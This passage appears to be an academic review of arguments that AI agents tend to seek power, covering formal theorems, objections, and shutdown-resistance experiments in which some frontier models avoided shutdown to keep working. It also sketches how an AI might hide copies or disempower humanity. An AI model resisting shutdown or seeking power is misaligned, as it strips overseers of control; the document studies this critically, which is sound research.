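In the top row, the upgrade is slightly more likely to be worse than better, because the robot has given up some places for others. In the middle row, the robot can reach 141 places, including all 21 original ones, so the upgrade is never worse. In the bottom row, the result depends on how far the robot can go.

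Several commenters had good reason to dislike Gallow's assumption that how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes similar ones. When neighbouring places have unrelated values, being able to travel further is worth no more than being able to travel somewhere else. But most goals we can describe give similar worlds similar values. An AI that wants digits of pi, for example, will value a billion digits and a billion and one almost equally, and will value two billion more highly.

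Gallow's result about even odds still holds despite this objection, because the mirror-image argument requires only that each whole set of desires be as likely as its reflection. But his minimum probability for each act no longer holds. Suppose Sia can have one, two or three cups of tea, and her liking for tea rises or falls steadily with the number of cups. Her desires still have equally likely mirror images, but she never likes two cups best. The formula gives that option at least a 25% chance.

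### Why Gallow doesn't expect catastrophe by default

Gallow doubts that any of the three tendencies makes human extinction likely. A world without people might be more predictable, but trying to get rid of them might not be, because nobody knows how they would respond. Removing people might protect Sia's later choices, or it might leave her with fewer, since thinking agents keep forcing one another to make decisions. If Sia wanted to preserve her desires, she might refuse to let anyone shut her down and change them. But people could also help her get what she wants, depending on what that is.

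He also insists that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Asked for a number between one and a billion, people are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either. Similarly, when he calls Sia biased towards an act, he means only that her chance of choosing it is greater than one divided by the number of available acts.

This is a fair warning about the small preference for certainty, but it understates the preference for keeping options open. In Take or Wait, Sia is very unlikely to follow any particular plan, yet she is very likely to wait, because most plans include waiting. Disempowering humanity could likewise be a step in many plans with different ends. Whether it is depends on what those plans require in the real world, and Gallow is right that we can't settle this by reasoning alone.

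Some people suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence would be more willing to acquire resources and technology because doing so would have fewer drawbacks for it. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is true of boredom, but less true of the time a plan takes or its chance of failing, which a more capable agent could reduce regardless of its desires.

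### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney tries to state the case for power as a convergent goal without describing a particular environment. His agents face a decision tree, a diagram of the choices and chance events that lead to each final outcome. They may rank the final outcomes in any order and, unlike the agents in Turner and colleagues' theorems, they collect no rewards along the way. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at each choice and produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. At any point in the tree, an agent can choose from a set of lotteries, one for each strategy it could follow from there.

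Tarsney calls an agent's utility function randomly generated if it comes from a probability distribution with these features:

- It favours no outcome over another. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes always gives an equally likely function.
- It excludes no region of possible utility functions, however small.
- It gives zero probability to complete indifference, because an agent that values every outcome equally has, in effect, no goals.

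He doesn't assume normal distributions, mirror images or independence. He defines three grades of convergence for a choice between two positions, one ranked above the other. Convergence is weak when a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strict when it is more likely to, and absolute when it chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution with the features above.

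Power, for Tarsney, is the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and "wide" can mean several things:

| Kind of power | When position X gives more power than position Y | Chance that a random agent chooses X |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and at least one more | More than 50% |
| Interiority | X also lets the agent adjust any of Y's lotteries slightly in every direction | 100% |
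| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once we swap some outcomes for others | At least 50% |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once we swap some outcomes for others | More than 50% |

With three outcomes, we can picture every possible lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners are A for certain, B for certain and C for certain. The lotteries available to the agent from each position form a region of the triangle.

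When one region contains another, the larger is never worse, because it offers every lottery that the smaller one does. The regions are convex, since an agent can mix strategies at random, so a straight line can separate any lottery found only in the larger region from the whole smaller region. Some utility function ranks everything on that lottery's side of the line above everything on the other side. Small changes to the function don't alter its preference for the extra lottery, and the distribution excludes no range of utility functions, so there is some chance that the agent has one of these. When neither region is better, the agent tosses a coin, so overall it is more likely to choose the larger region.

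With interiority, meaning that the larger region surrounds the smaller one, every agent that isn't completely indifferent chooses the more powerful position. Starting from the best lottery in the smaller region, the agent can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more and still be inside the larger region. It would therefore accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the more powerful position.

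Swapping outcomes lets us compare positions that offer different things, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Tarsney describes an agent that can go up or down. Going up gives it outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, the first with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the second with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power in the sense of permuted inclusion. Yet any agent that prefers A to B goes up, and any agent that prefers B to A goes down, so the odds are even. The second lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway.

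Permuted interiority, in which the larger region surrounds a swapped copy of the smaller one, avoids this problem. Some agents are indifferent between the smaller region and its copy but strictly prefer the larger region to both. Agents that like the smaller region very slightly more than the copy will then prefer the larger region too, which raises the odds of choosing it above even. Some agents still choose less power, such as one that strongly prefers B to A and takes a near-certain B over a wide choice of lotteries that all make A very likely.

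Tarsney thinks inclusion and interiority cover much of the usual list of instrumental goals. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery. If the agent could produce the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival never leaves it with fewer lotteries and usually gives it more. Free information can't reduce the agent's options either, because the agent could ignore what it learned. Tarsney is more tentative about resources, because the assumption that money or computing power improves an agent's chances of achieving *any* end is an idealisation.

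Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is worth having, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney admits that his results for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but replies that they apply to more than free gifts, because they imply that agents would take risks for power. He also concedes that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so one option will rarely, if ever, include everything that another offers.

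### A certain outcome or a coin toss

We can see what happens without inclusion by changing the two-door example. The narrow door still leads to A. The wide door now leads to B or C by coin toss, so the agent can no longer choose between them.

Suppose an agent gives its favourite outcome a utility of 1, its least favourite 0 and the one in between *m*. It takes the narrow door if A is its favourite and the wide door if A is its least favourite. If A is in between, the narrow door has utility *m* and the coin toss has expected utility 1/2, so the agent takes the narrow door only if *m* is more than 1/2. Each position for A is equally likely, because the distribution favours no outcome. The share of agents that take the narrow door is therefore 1/3 + *q*/3, where *q* is the chance that *m* is more than 1/2.

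| What the middle outcome is usually like | *q* | Share choosing A | Share choosing the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good as the best | 90% | 63% | 37% |
| As often above the halfway point as below it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Nearly as bad as the worst | 10% | 37% | 63% |

All three rows treat A, B and C alike but give different predictions, so symmetry between the outcomes isn't enough to settle this choice. It was enough when agents could choose freely between B and C, and two thirds of them took the wide door whatever the value of *m*.

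In Gallow's model, each agent that likes its middle outcome has a mirror image that dislikes it, and the two are equally likely, so he would predict even odds. Tarsney doesn't assume this balance and so makes no prediction.

He proves that this problem is unavoidable, because no ranking of all positions by power can guarantee that a random agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions and equally likely to choose either if they tie. His proof uses three outcomes and compares two abilities. One lets the agent rule out an outcome and get an even chance of the other two. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

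An agent that is easy to please, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, expects a utility of 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and 4/5 from boosting a good one. An agent that is hard to please, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, expects 1/2 from ruling out a bad outcome and 3/5 from boosting the good one. We can choose a distribution in which nearly all agents are easy to please, or one in which nearly all are hard to please, without favouring any outcome or excluding any utility function. So neither ability is more powerful in a sense that lets us predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

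### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney expects that we can better predict the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could be in a better position, whether it is easy or hard to please. Absolute power is an idealisation, but nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

We can use the three outcomes to see why such an agent is easier to predict. Suppose it faces an even three-way lottery over A, B and C, but can instead make a bid for absolute power that succeeds with probability *p*. If the bid succeeds, the agent picks its favourite outcome, and if it fails, the agent gets its least favourite. The bid is worth *p* and the lottery is worth (1 + *m*)/3, which is always between 1/3 and 2/3. Every agent therefore makes the bid if *p* is more than 2/3, and none does if *p*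 is less than 1/3. If *p* is in between, we need to know something about *m* to predict the choice.

The agents in this example have poor prospects if they do nothing. An agent that expected to get 95% of what it wanted by cooperating would need more than a 95% chance of success. Tarsney similarly says that absolute power would tempt most agents unless they already had very good prospects or seeking power meant giving up a great deal. He thinks we might learn relatively little from convergence about AI agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and pursuing power means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

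An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without taking any from others. He imagines very deferential friends who are ordering a pizza and happen to agree on the toppings. Each could have any pizza by asking for it, so each has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't defer to one another, an agent can get its way only if the others can't stop it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power would also mean taking it from others, which is the part of the question that matters most to humanity.

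### Is there a neutral way to count goals?

One commenter on Gallow's draft thought that talking about random goals, or what "most goals" favour, was "highly arbitrary at best and incoherent at worst". In his view, the only non-arbitrary way to weigh goals is by how often our actual training methods would produce them. Gallow had told another critic that he chose the most natural distribution he could think of, out of charity to the convergence thesis, and that he would welcome a better one.

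The objection is much stronger against some predictions than others. When one position is better than another in the sense of interiority, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, so we don't have to assume anything about how likely different goals are. To predict that two thirds of agents will choose the wide door when they can pick B or C, we only have to assume that A, B and C are equally likely to be an agent's favourite. If a coin decides between B and C instead, we also have to know how agents tend to value their middle outcome, and we can't infer that from ignorance of their goals.

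Even the assumption that each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite depends on how we list the outcomes. If we combine B and C, most goals no longer favour the wide door. Tarsney's condition that no outcome is favoured has the same problem, because it applies to whichever list we start with. So the critic is right that we can't derive the proportion of goals that favour power from the orthogonality thesis alone. But we may still be able to predict some choices before studying training, because an option that is better for every goal on the list is better however we weight the goals.

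But it has to be better for every goal on the list, and Gallow's grand worlds make this very hard. If Sia can care about which act she performs, two acts never share an outcome, so neither can offer everything the other does. For example, surviving and doing nothing is then a different outcome from being destroyed, even if the rest of history is the same, and Sia might prefer to be destroyed.

Tarsney's main results concern agents that care only about final outcomes. He acknowledges that an agent might simply dislike seeking power, in which case no goal would be absolutely convergent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it, so power might still be the more probable choice. This seems plausible when attraction and aversion are equally likely. If an AI's builders trained it to dislike seizing control, we would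 have a reason to think they aren't equally likely.

### How far do Gallow and Tarsney disagree?

Gallow's claim that any two acts have even odds of being chosen is about single acts or whole plans. Tarsney's claim that agents are more likely to choose power is about positions from which an agent still has choices to make, so the two claims need not contradict each other. Gallow also finds that agents favour acts that give them more choices later, which is close to Tarsney's view, but he doesn't think this amounts to seeking power in any natural sense of the word.

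Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly about what agents care about. If only final outcomes matter to an agent, more options can't hurt it, and Tarsney's case for survival and free information is strong. If the agent also cares about how it gets there, or if thinking through a long list of options takes effort, Gallow's doubts have more force. Gallow also argues that random agents will often preserve their desires. Tarsney's results don't apply to goal preservation, because his agents are certain that their utilities will never change.

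They also differ in what they count as worrying. Gallow disputes Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the *default* outcome, and a slight tendency is much too weak to establish that claim. Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". Both can be right, since a risk can be serious without being the most likely outcome. Tarsney would most like to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chances are limited and it would lose a great deal by failing. He says we would need well-motivated assumptions about the distribution its goals come from and about what it would stand to lose to calculate this.

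## Do convergence results show what agents will actually do?

We can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that power would serve most possible goals. We also need to know how the agent weighs its goals against one another and how it came to have them. This is why Thorstad separates Goal Realization (power would help with many goals) from Goal Pursuit (many agents would pursue it) and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree). Bostrom connects the first claim to the second only with the word "implying".

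### Agents with several goals

Goal Realization is about goals, whereas Goal Pursuit is about agents, which usually have more than one goal. Thorstad has no doubt that money would help him achieve many of his goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) applies this to survival. Staying switched on may help an AI achieve one goal but work against another, such as respecting what people want. The premise must therefore be that staying on serves a wide range of sets of goals, each taken as a whole. We can't check that without knowing which goals are in each set and how much weight each goal has.

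Suppose a delivery robot has two goals, delivering parcels and obeying requests to shut down. It assigns a value of 1 to each parcel delivered and −50 to ignoring a request. If someone asks it to shut down when it has ten parcels left, it complies, but with a hundred left it ignores the request. Staying on serves the parcel goal in both cases, so we can't predict what the robot will do from that fact alone.

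The formal results partly avoid this problem. The utility functions in Gallow's and Tarsney's work cover everything an agent cares about, so when an option has the highest expected utility, every competing concern has already been counted. But some possible utility functions give great weight to obeying people, and we can't say that few agents will have such a function without a claim about which functions are common.

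Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that agents can pursue a goal to different degrees. Most people pursue money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks people rarely try to rule the world partly because the odds are poor, but also because most find world domination unappealing. Anyone who expects AI agents to pursue power to that degree has to explain why they would be willing to disempower humanity to get it.

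### What Turner and colleagues prove

Since informal arguments have left many critics unconvinced, some researchers have tried to prove that agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad focuses on the theorems Turner and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, because most later theorems build on them.

In the main example, an agent starts in what we can call a hallway. It can enter the left room, enter the right room, or be switched off for good, and it can never return to the hallway. Past its entrance, each room has two places. In the right room, the agent can stay in either place or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in only one place, and if it visits the other, it must leave at the next step. So the right room offers the most options and being switched off offers the fewest.

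This environment is a Markov decision process with eight states: the hallway, the off state, two entrances and four places. A reward function, R, gives each state a number, which the agent collects for every time step it spends there. The discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count, so that a reward *t* steps away is worth γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. V*(s, γ) is the largest total that the agent can expect from state s onwards. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

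POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is an average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step. Power is therefore roughly how well an agent could do from that state on, averaged over the goals it might have.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present:

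| State | What the agent can get from there | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | One random reward, for ever | 0.50 |
| The place in the left room where it can stay | That place's reward, or a mix of both places' rewards | 0.58 |
| Either place in the right room | The better of two random rewards, for ever | 0.67 |

This definition of power doesn't guarantee that optimal agents will seek it. In another small environment, one first move leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3. If the rewards are random, the move to the higher-power state is optimal only a third of the time, because it is usually a detour.

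The power of a state also depends on how likely we think each reward function is. If we were sure that an agent's only reward came from being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues deal with this by proving results about "most" reward functions. They take any reward function and consider every version that assigns the same numbers to the states in a different order. One action tends to be optimal over another if, whichever reward function they start with, it is optimal under at least as many versions as the other. The proof resembles the swapping argument in the two-door example. If the states on the right include a relabelled copy of the states on the left, every version that makes left optimal has a counterpart that makes right optimal.

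Thorstad uses a reward function that gives 3 to being off, 2 to each place in the left room, 1 to each place in the right room and 0 to the other three states. An agent with this function switches itself off. But there are 1,680 ways to distribute those eight numbers over the eight states. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, being off is best in 321 of them and staying on is best in 1,210, nearly four times as many. The two tie in the other 149.

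The theorem about shutdown covers agents that maximise average reward. An agent that cared only about the next step would be as likely to prefer the off state as either entrance. Thorstad's summary extends the result to every discount rate, which is more than Turner and colleagues prove, but none of his objections depends on that extension.

### Avoiding shutdown and seeking control

Thorstad first objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. In the risk argument, shutdown avoidance is a reply to the view that we could simply switch off an AI that was trying to disempower us. It explains why such an AI would be hard to stop, but not why an AI would try to disempower anyone.

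Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But they say their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and that they don't yet understand formally when agents that seek power in their sense disempower others. Their definition of power doesn't settle this, because an agent that seeks power could want to be in the best possible position to save the whales. Gallow also finds that agents tend to keep their options open, but he doubts that getting rid of people would help them do so.

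Defenders can reply that avoiding shutdown isn't always harmless, because people control the off switch. If people are the only threat to an AI's continued operation, it can protect itself only by taking some of that control away. How much it would have to take depends on the situation. It might hide one copy on a forgotten server, or it might conclude that no copy was safe while people could still look for it. Only in the second case would it have a reason to disempower humanity. The theorem about the two rooms can't be used to determine which case is more likely, because its model includes no people.

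### Dreamland

Thorstad then replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of each room, so the same reasoning implies that most reward functions favour going there. Suppose Dreamland has 1,000 states and a reward function rewards being in only one state. This function has 1,007 versions, one for each state in the whole environment. For an agent that maximises average reward, 1,000 of them favour Dreamland, four favour a room and three favour neither.

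Thorstad thinks this leaves the defenders with two bad options. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then we could remove the threat by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar Dreamland's states are and value them all about equally. He has considerable sympathy for this answer, but defenders who accept it must give up the method of counting permutations, because most permutations assign unrelated values to those states. It also means we can't infer much from being off being a single state, because a thousand nearly identical states would have the same effect on the agent.

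The second answer seems right, and defenders can accept it. An AI whose goal is to earn money or cure diseases gains nothing from any part of Dreamland, so it would avoid Dreamland for the same reason it would avoid being off. That reason depends on the AI's goals, not on the number of states. Defenders would have to stop claiming that they can predict shutdown avoidance without assuming anything about goals. They could still predict it for agents whose goals concern the outside world, at least where no other goal outweighs those.

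### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad's last objection to the theorems is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on permuted versions of them. The agent that assigns a reward of 3 to being off will switch itself off, even though a different choice would be better under 1,210 rearrangements of its rewards. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

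He illustrates this with his own values, which put helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have had those values, even with different parents and a different upbringing. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her, most permutations of his values favour a crime, but that hardly makes him more likely to be a criminal.

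Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, noting that their vote counts every permutation equally, although some may be likelier than others in practice. They say that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a claim about how hard AI is to design, which the theorems don't establish.

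Thorstad's comparison with his own upbringing also has limits, because developers have much less experience of giving goals to highly capable AI than parents have of raising children who don't rob old ladies. He says that a superintelligence would need far less than a perfect capacity for moral learning to conclude that eliminating itself was better than disempowering humanity. It might well reach that conclusion, but it could still fail to act on it, like the professor of ethics who doesn't care about cruelty.

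A later theorem, from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that agents are perfectly optimal. It covers any decision-maker that is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In one toy example, a decision-maker with six settings chooses A on setting 1 and B on the other five. If it chose A on every setting, it would not be retargetable. For most settings, retargetable decision-makers end up in the larger set of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that includes this work, warns that highly retargetable training procedures may eventually produce agents that seek power over humans.

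This is closer to how developers make AI systems, since they can use much the same training procedure for many different goals. But the theorem is still based on counting settings. If engineers always put the six-way decision-maker on setting 1, it always chooses A, whatever it would choose on the other five. To predict what a trained AI will do, we need to know how reliably its developers can get the settings they intend.

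### Arguing from the goals that training produces

Defenders can respond by dropping the claim about almost all possible goals and arguing from the goals that training is likely to produce. The argument then relies much less on the orthogonality thesis. Tarsney uses the thesis to deny that high intelligence *guarantees* any particular final goals, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. Combined with his separate premise that alignment is difficult, this suggests that if agents tend to seek power by default, we shouldn't be extremely confident that training has removed the tendency, however intelligent the AI is.

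Tarsney was responding in part to Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the same critique. His use of the orthogonality thesis leaves open how likely each goal is, so most trained AI systems might have goals that favour power, or very few might.

However, someone who argues from the goals that training produces has to show that those goals tend to favour power, because Tarsney derives the default tendency from randomly generated utility functions. Tarsney's results are consistent with real systems being predictably disinclined to seek power, or sharing our values well enough that their power would be benign. The argument's conclusion would also apply only to AI built with the training methods in question.

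### How badly misaligned would an AI have to be?

The usual way to fill this gap is what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. Its premises are that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents, and that such agents would probably pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Its conclusion is Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

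The difficulty is that "misaligned" covers both slight and severe misalignment. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to take over the world. The premise about disempowerment is plausible only if the misalignment is much worse than that, and it is harder to show that people will deploy many agents that are so badly misaligned.

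Thorstad suggests two ways an AI could be misaligned enough. It could give far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it could value another goal so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh human disempowerment, which he calls rapid swamping. The delivery robot is a small-scale example of swamping, since it does respect shutdown requests, but a hundred parcels are enough to override that respect. An AI could care about people and still be dangerous if it had enough to gain.

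Training has gone wrong in many cases. Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Even when the reward is right, a system can learn the wrong lesson from it. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Such goals could be hard to detect in an advanced system, especially one with a reason to hide them.

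Thorstad replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems and that none shows nearly as much misalignment as the argument needs. He thinks language models are less likely to make such mistakes because they understand a good deal about morality and about what people mean. He tested this on Stuart Russell's story of a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. He told GPT-4o, which he admits is far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would do the same. GPT-4o answered that it would not, because it would want to save lives without causing needless harm. It also rejected collecting keys while ignoring chests.

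GPT-4o clearly recognized that following the instruction literally would be monstrous. But its answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do midway through a long task, when the harmful step may look like an ordinary shortcut and nobody is asking about ethics.

Suppose that a group of agents working on such a task broke into another company's computers because the access would help them finish. That would be the kind of instrumental step that worries defenders of the risk argument. It wouldn't show convergence, which requires agents with very different final goals to adopt the same means. Nor would it show that the agents wanted power beyond what seemed useful for the task.

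### Experiments on shutdown

Experiments on shutdown test one item from the convergence list more directly. Thorstad examines the most comprehensive experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and continued between 88% and 95% of the time.

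When the user told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others lowered its rate to 2%.

Thorstad doesn't find the original result surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also points out that staying on did no harm in this experiment, and that most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. A team at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained exactly how to let the shutdown happen. It also disappeared when the models learned that the shutdown's purpose was to wipe and replace them with a more capable system.

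That last finding is hard to square with a desire to survive for its own sake. It is less of a problem for instrumental convergence, because an agent that only wanted the problems solved might not object if a better solver replaced it. The experiments also show that resistance can depend heavily on how people word their instructions, which is somewhat reassuring, but only if the people in charge of a dangerous AI word theirs well.

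### What happened to one model during training

If the argument depends on the goals that training produces, it would help to know how a system's behaviour changes during training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied this in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The model first learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then from comparisons between better and worse answers (preference training). The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in areas such as maths and coding and rewards the correct ones.

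The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks for any steps that humans might not immediately notice. In another, the model has to report on a delayed project to a boss who may replace it. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for behaviour such as deception, evading shutdown or self-replication. A score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

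| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% |

The rate rose early, then fell to less than half its starting value. The researchers tested a larger model from the same family only twice, after supervised fine-tuning and at the end, and its rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

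The samples are small, so each task accounts for 1.3 percentage points and the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 16% to 36% for the first figure in the table and about 5% to 20% for the last. Comparing the same tasks at the two stages gives better evidence that the fall is real, since the behaviour disappeared from 13 tasks and appeared in only three new ones. The paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for tests of this fall (0.015 and 0.03 in one, 0.009 and 0.02 in the other), but all four are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

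The peak at step 200 is more doubtful. A second AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only about 55% of the responses at that step, and two judges that each flagged 46% of responses at random would agree on about half. For the final model, the judges agreed on 88% of responses, compared with about 79% if each had flagged 12% at random. The researchers also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). If the later copies reasoned for longer, more of their responses may have been cut off before they reached a plan, which could explain part of the fall.

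The result counts against the expectation that more reinforcement learning always makes a model behave more instrumentally. It is much weaker evidence against the instrumental convergence thesis, which concerns capable agents that pursue goals. As Alparslan and colleagues point out, a reward for correct answers in maths or coding gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or evade shutdown. A model's written response to an imaginary situation also doesn't show whether it has a corresponding goal. For example, a lower score in the benchmark's category for strategically appearing aligned could mean that the model reasons less about deceiving people, or only that it expresses such reasoning less often.

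A more direct test of convergence would be to train otherwise identical agents towards many different goals, give them real opportunities to gain resources or avoid shutdown, and count how many take them. Taking those opportunities would also have to conflict with other goals the agents have, or the test would not show how much they would give up for power.
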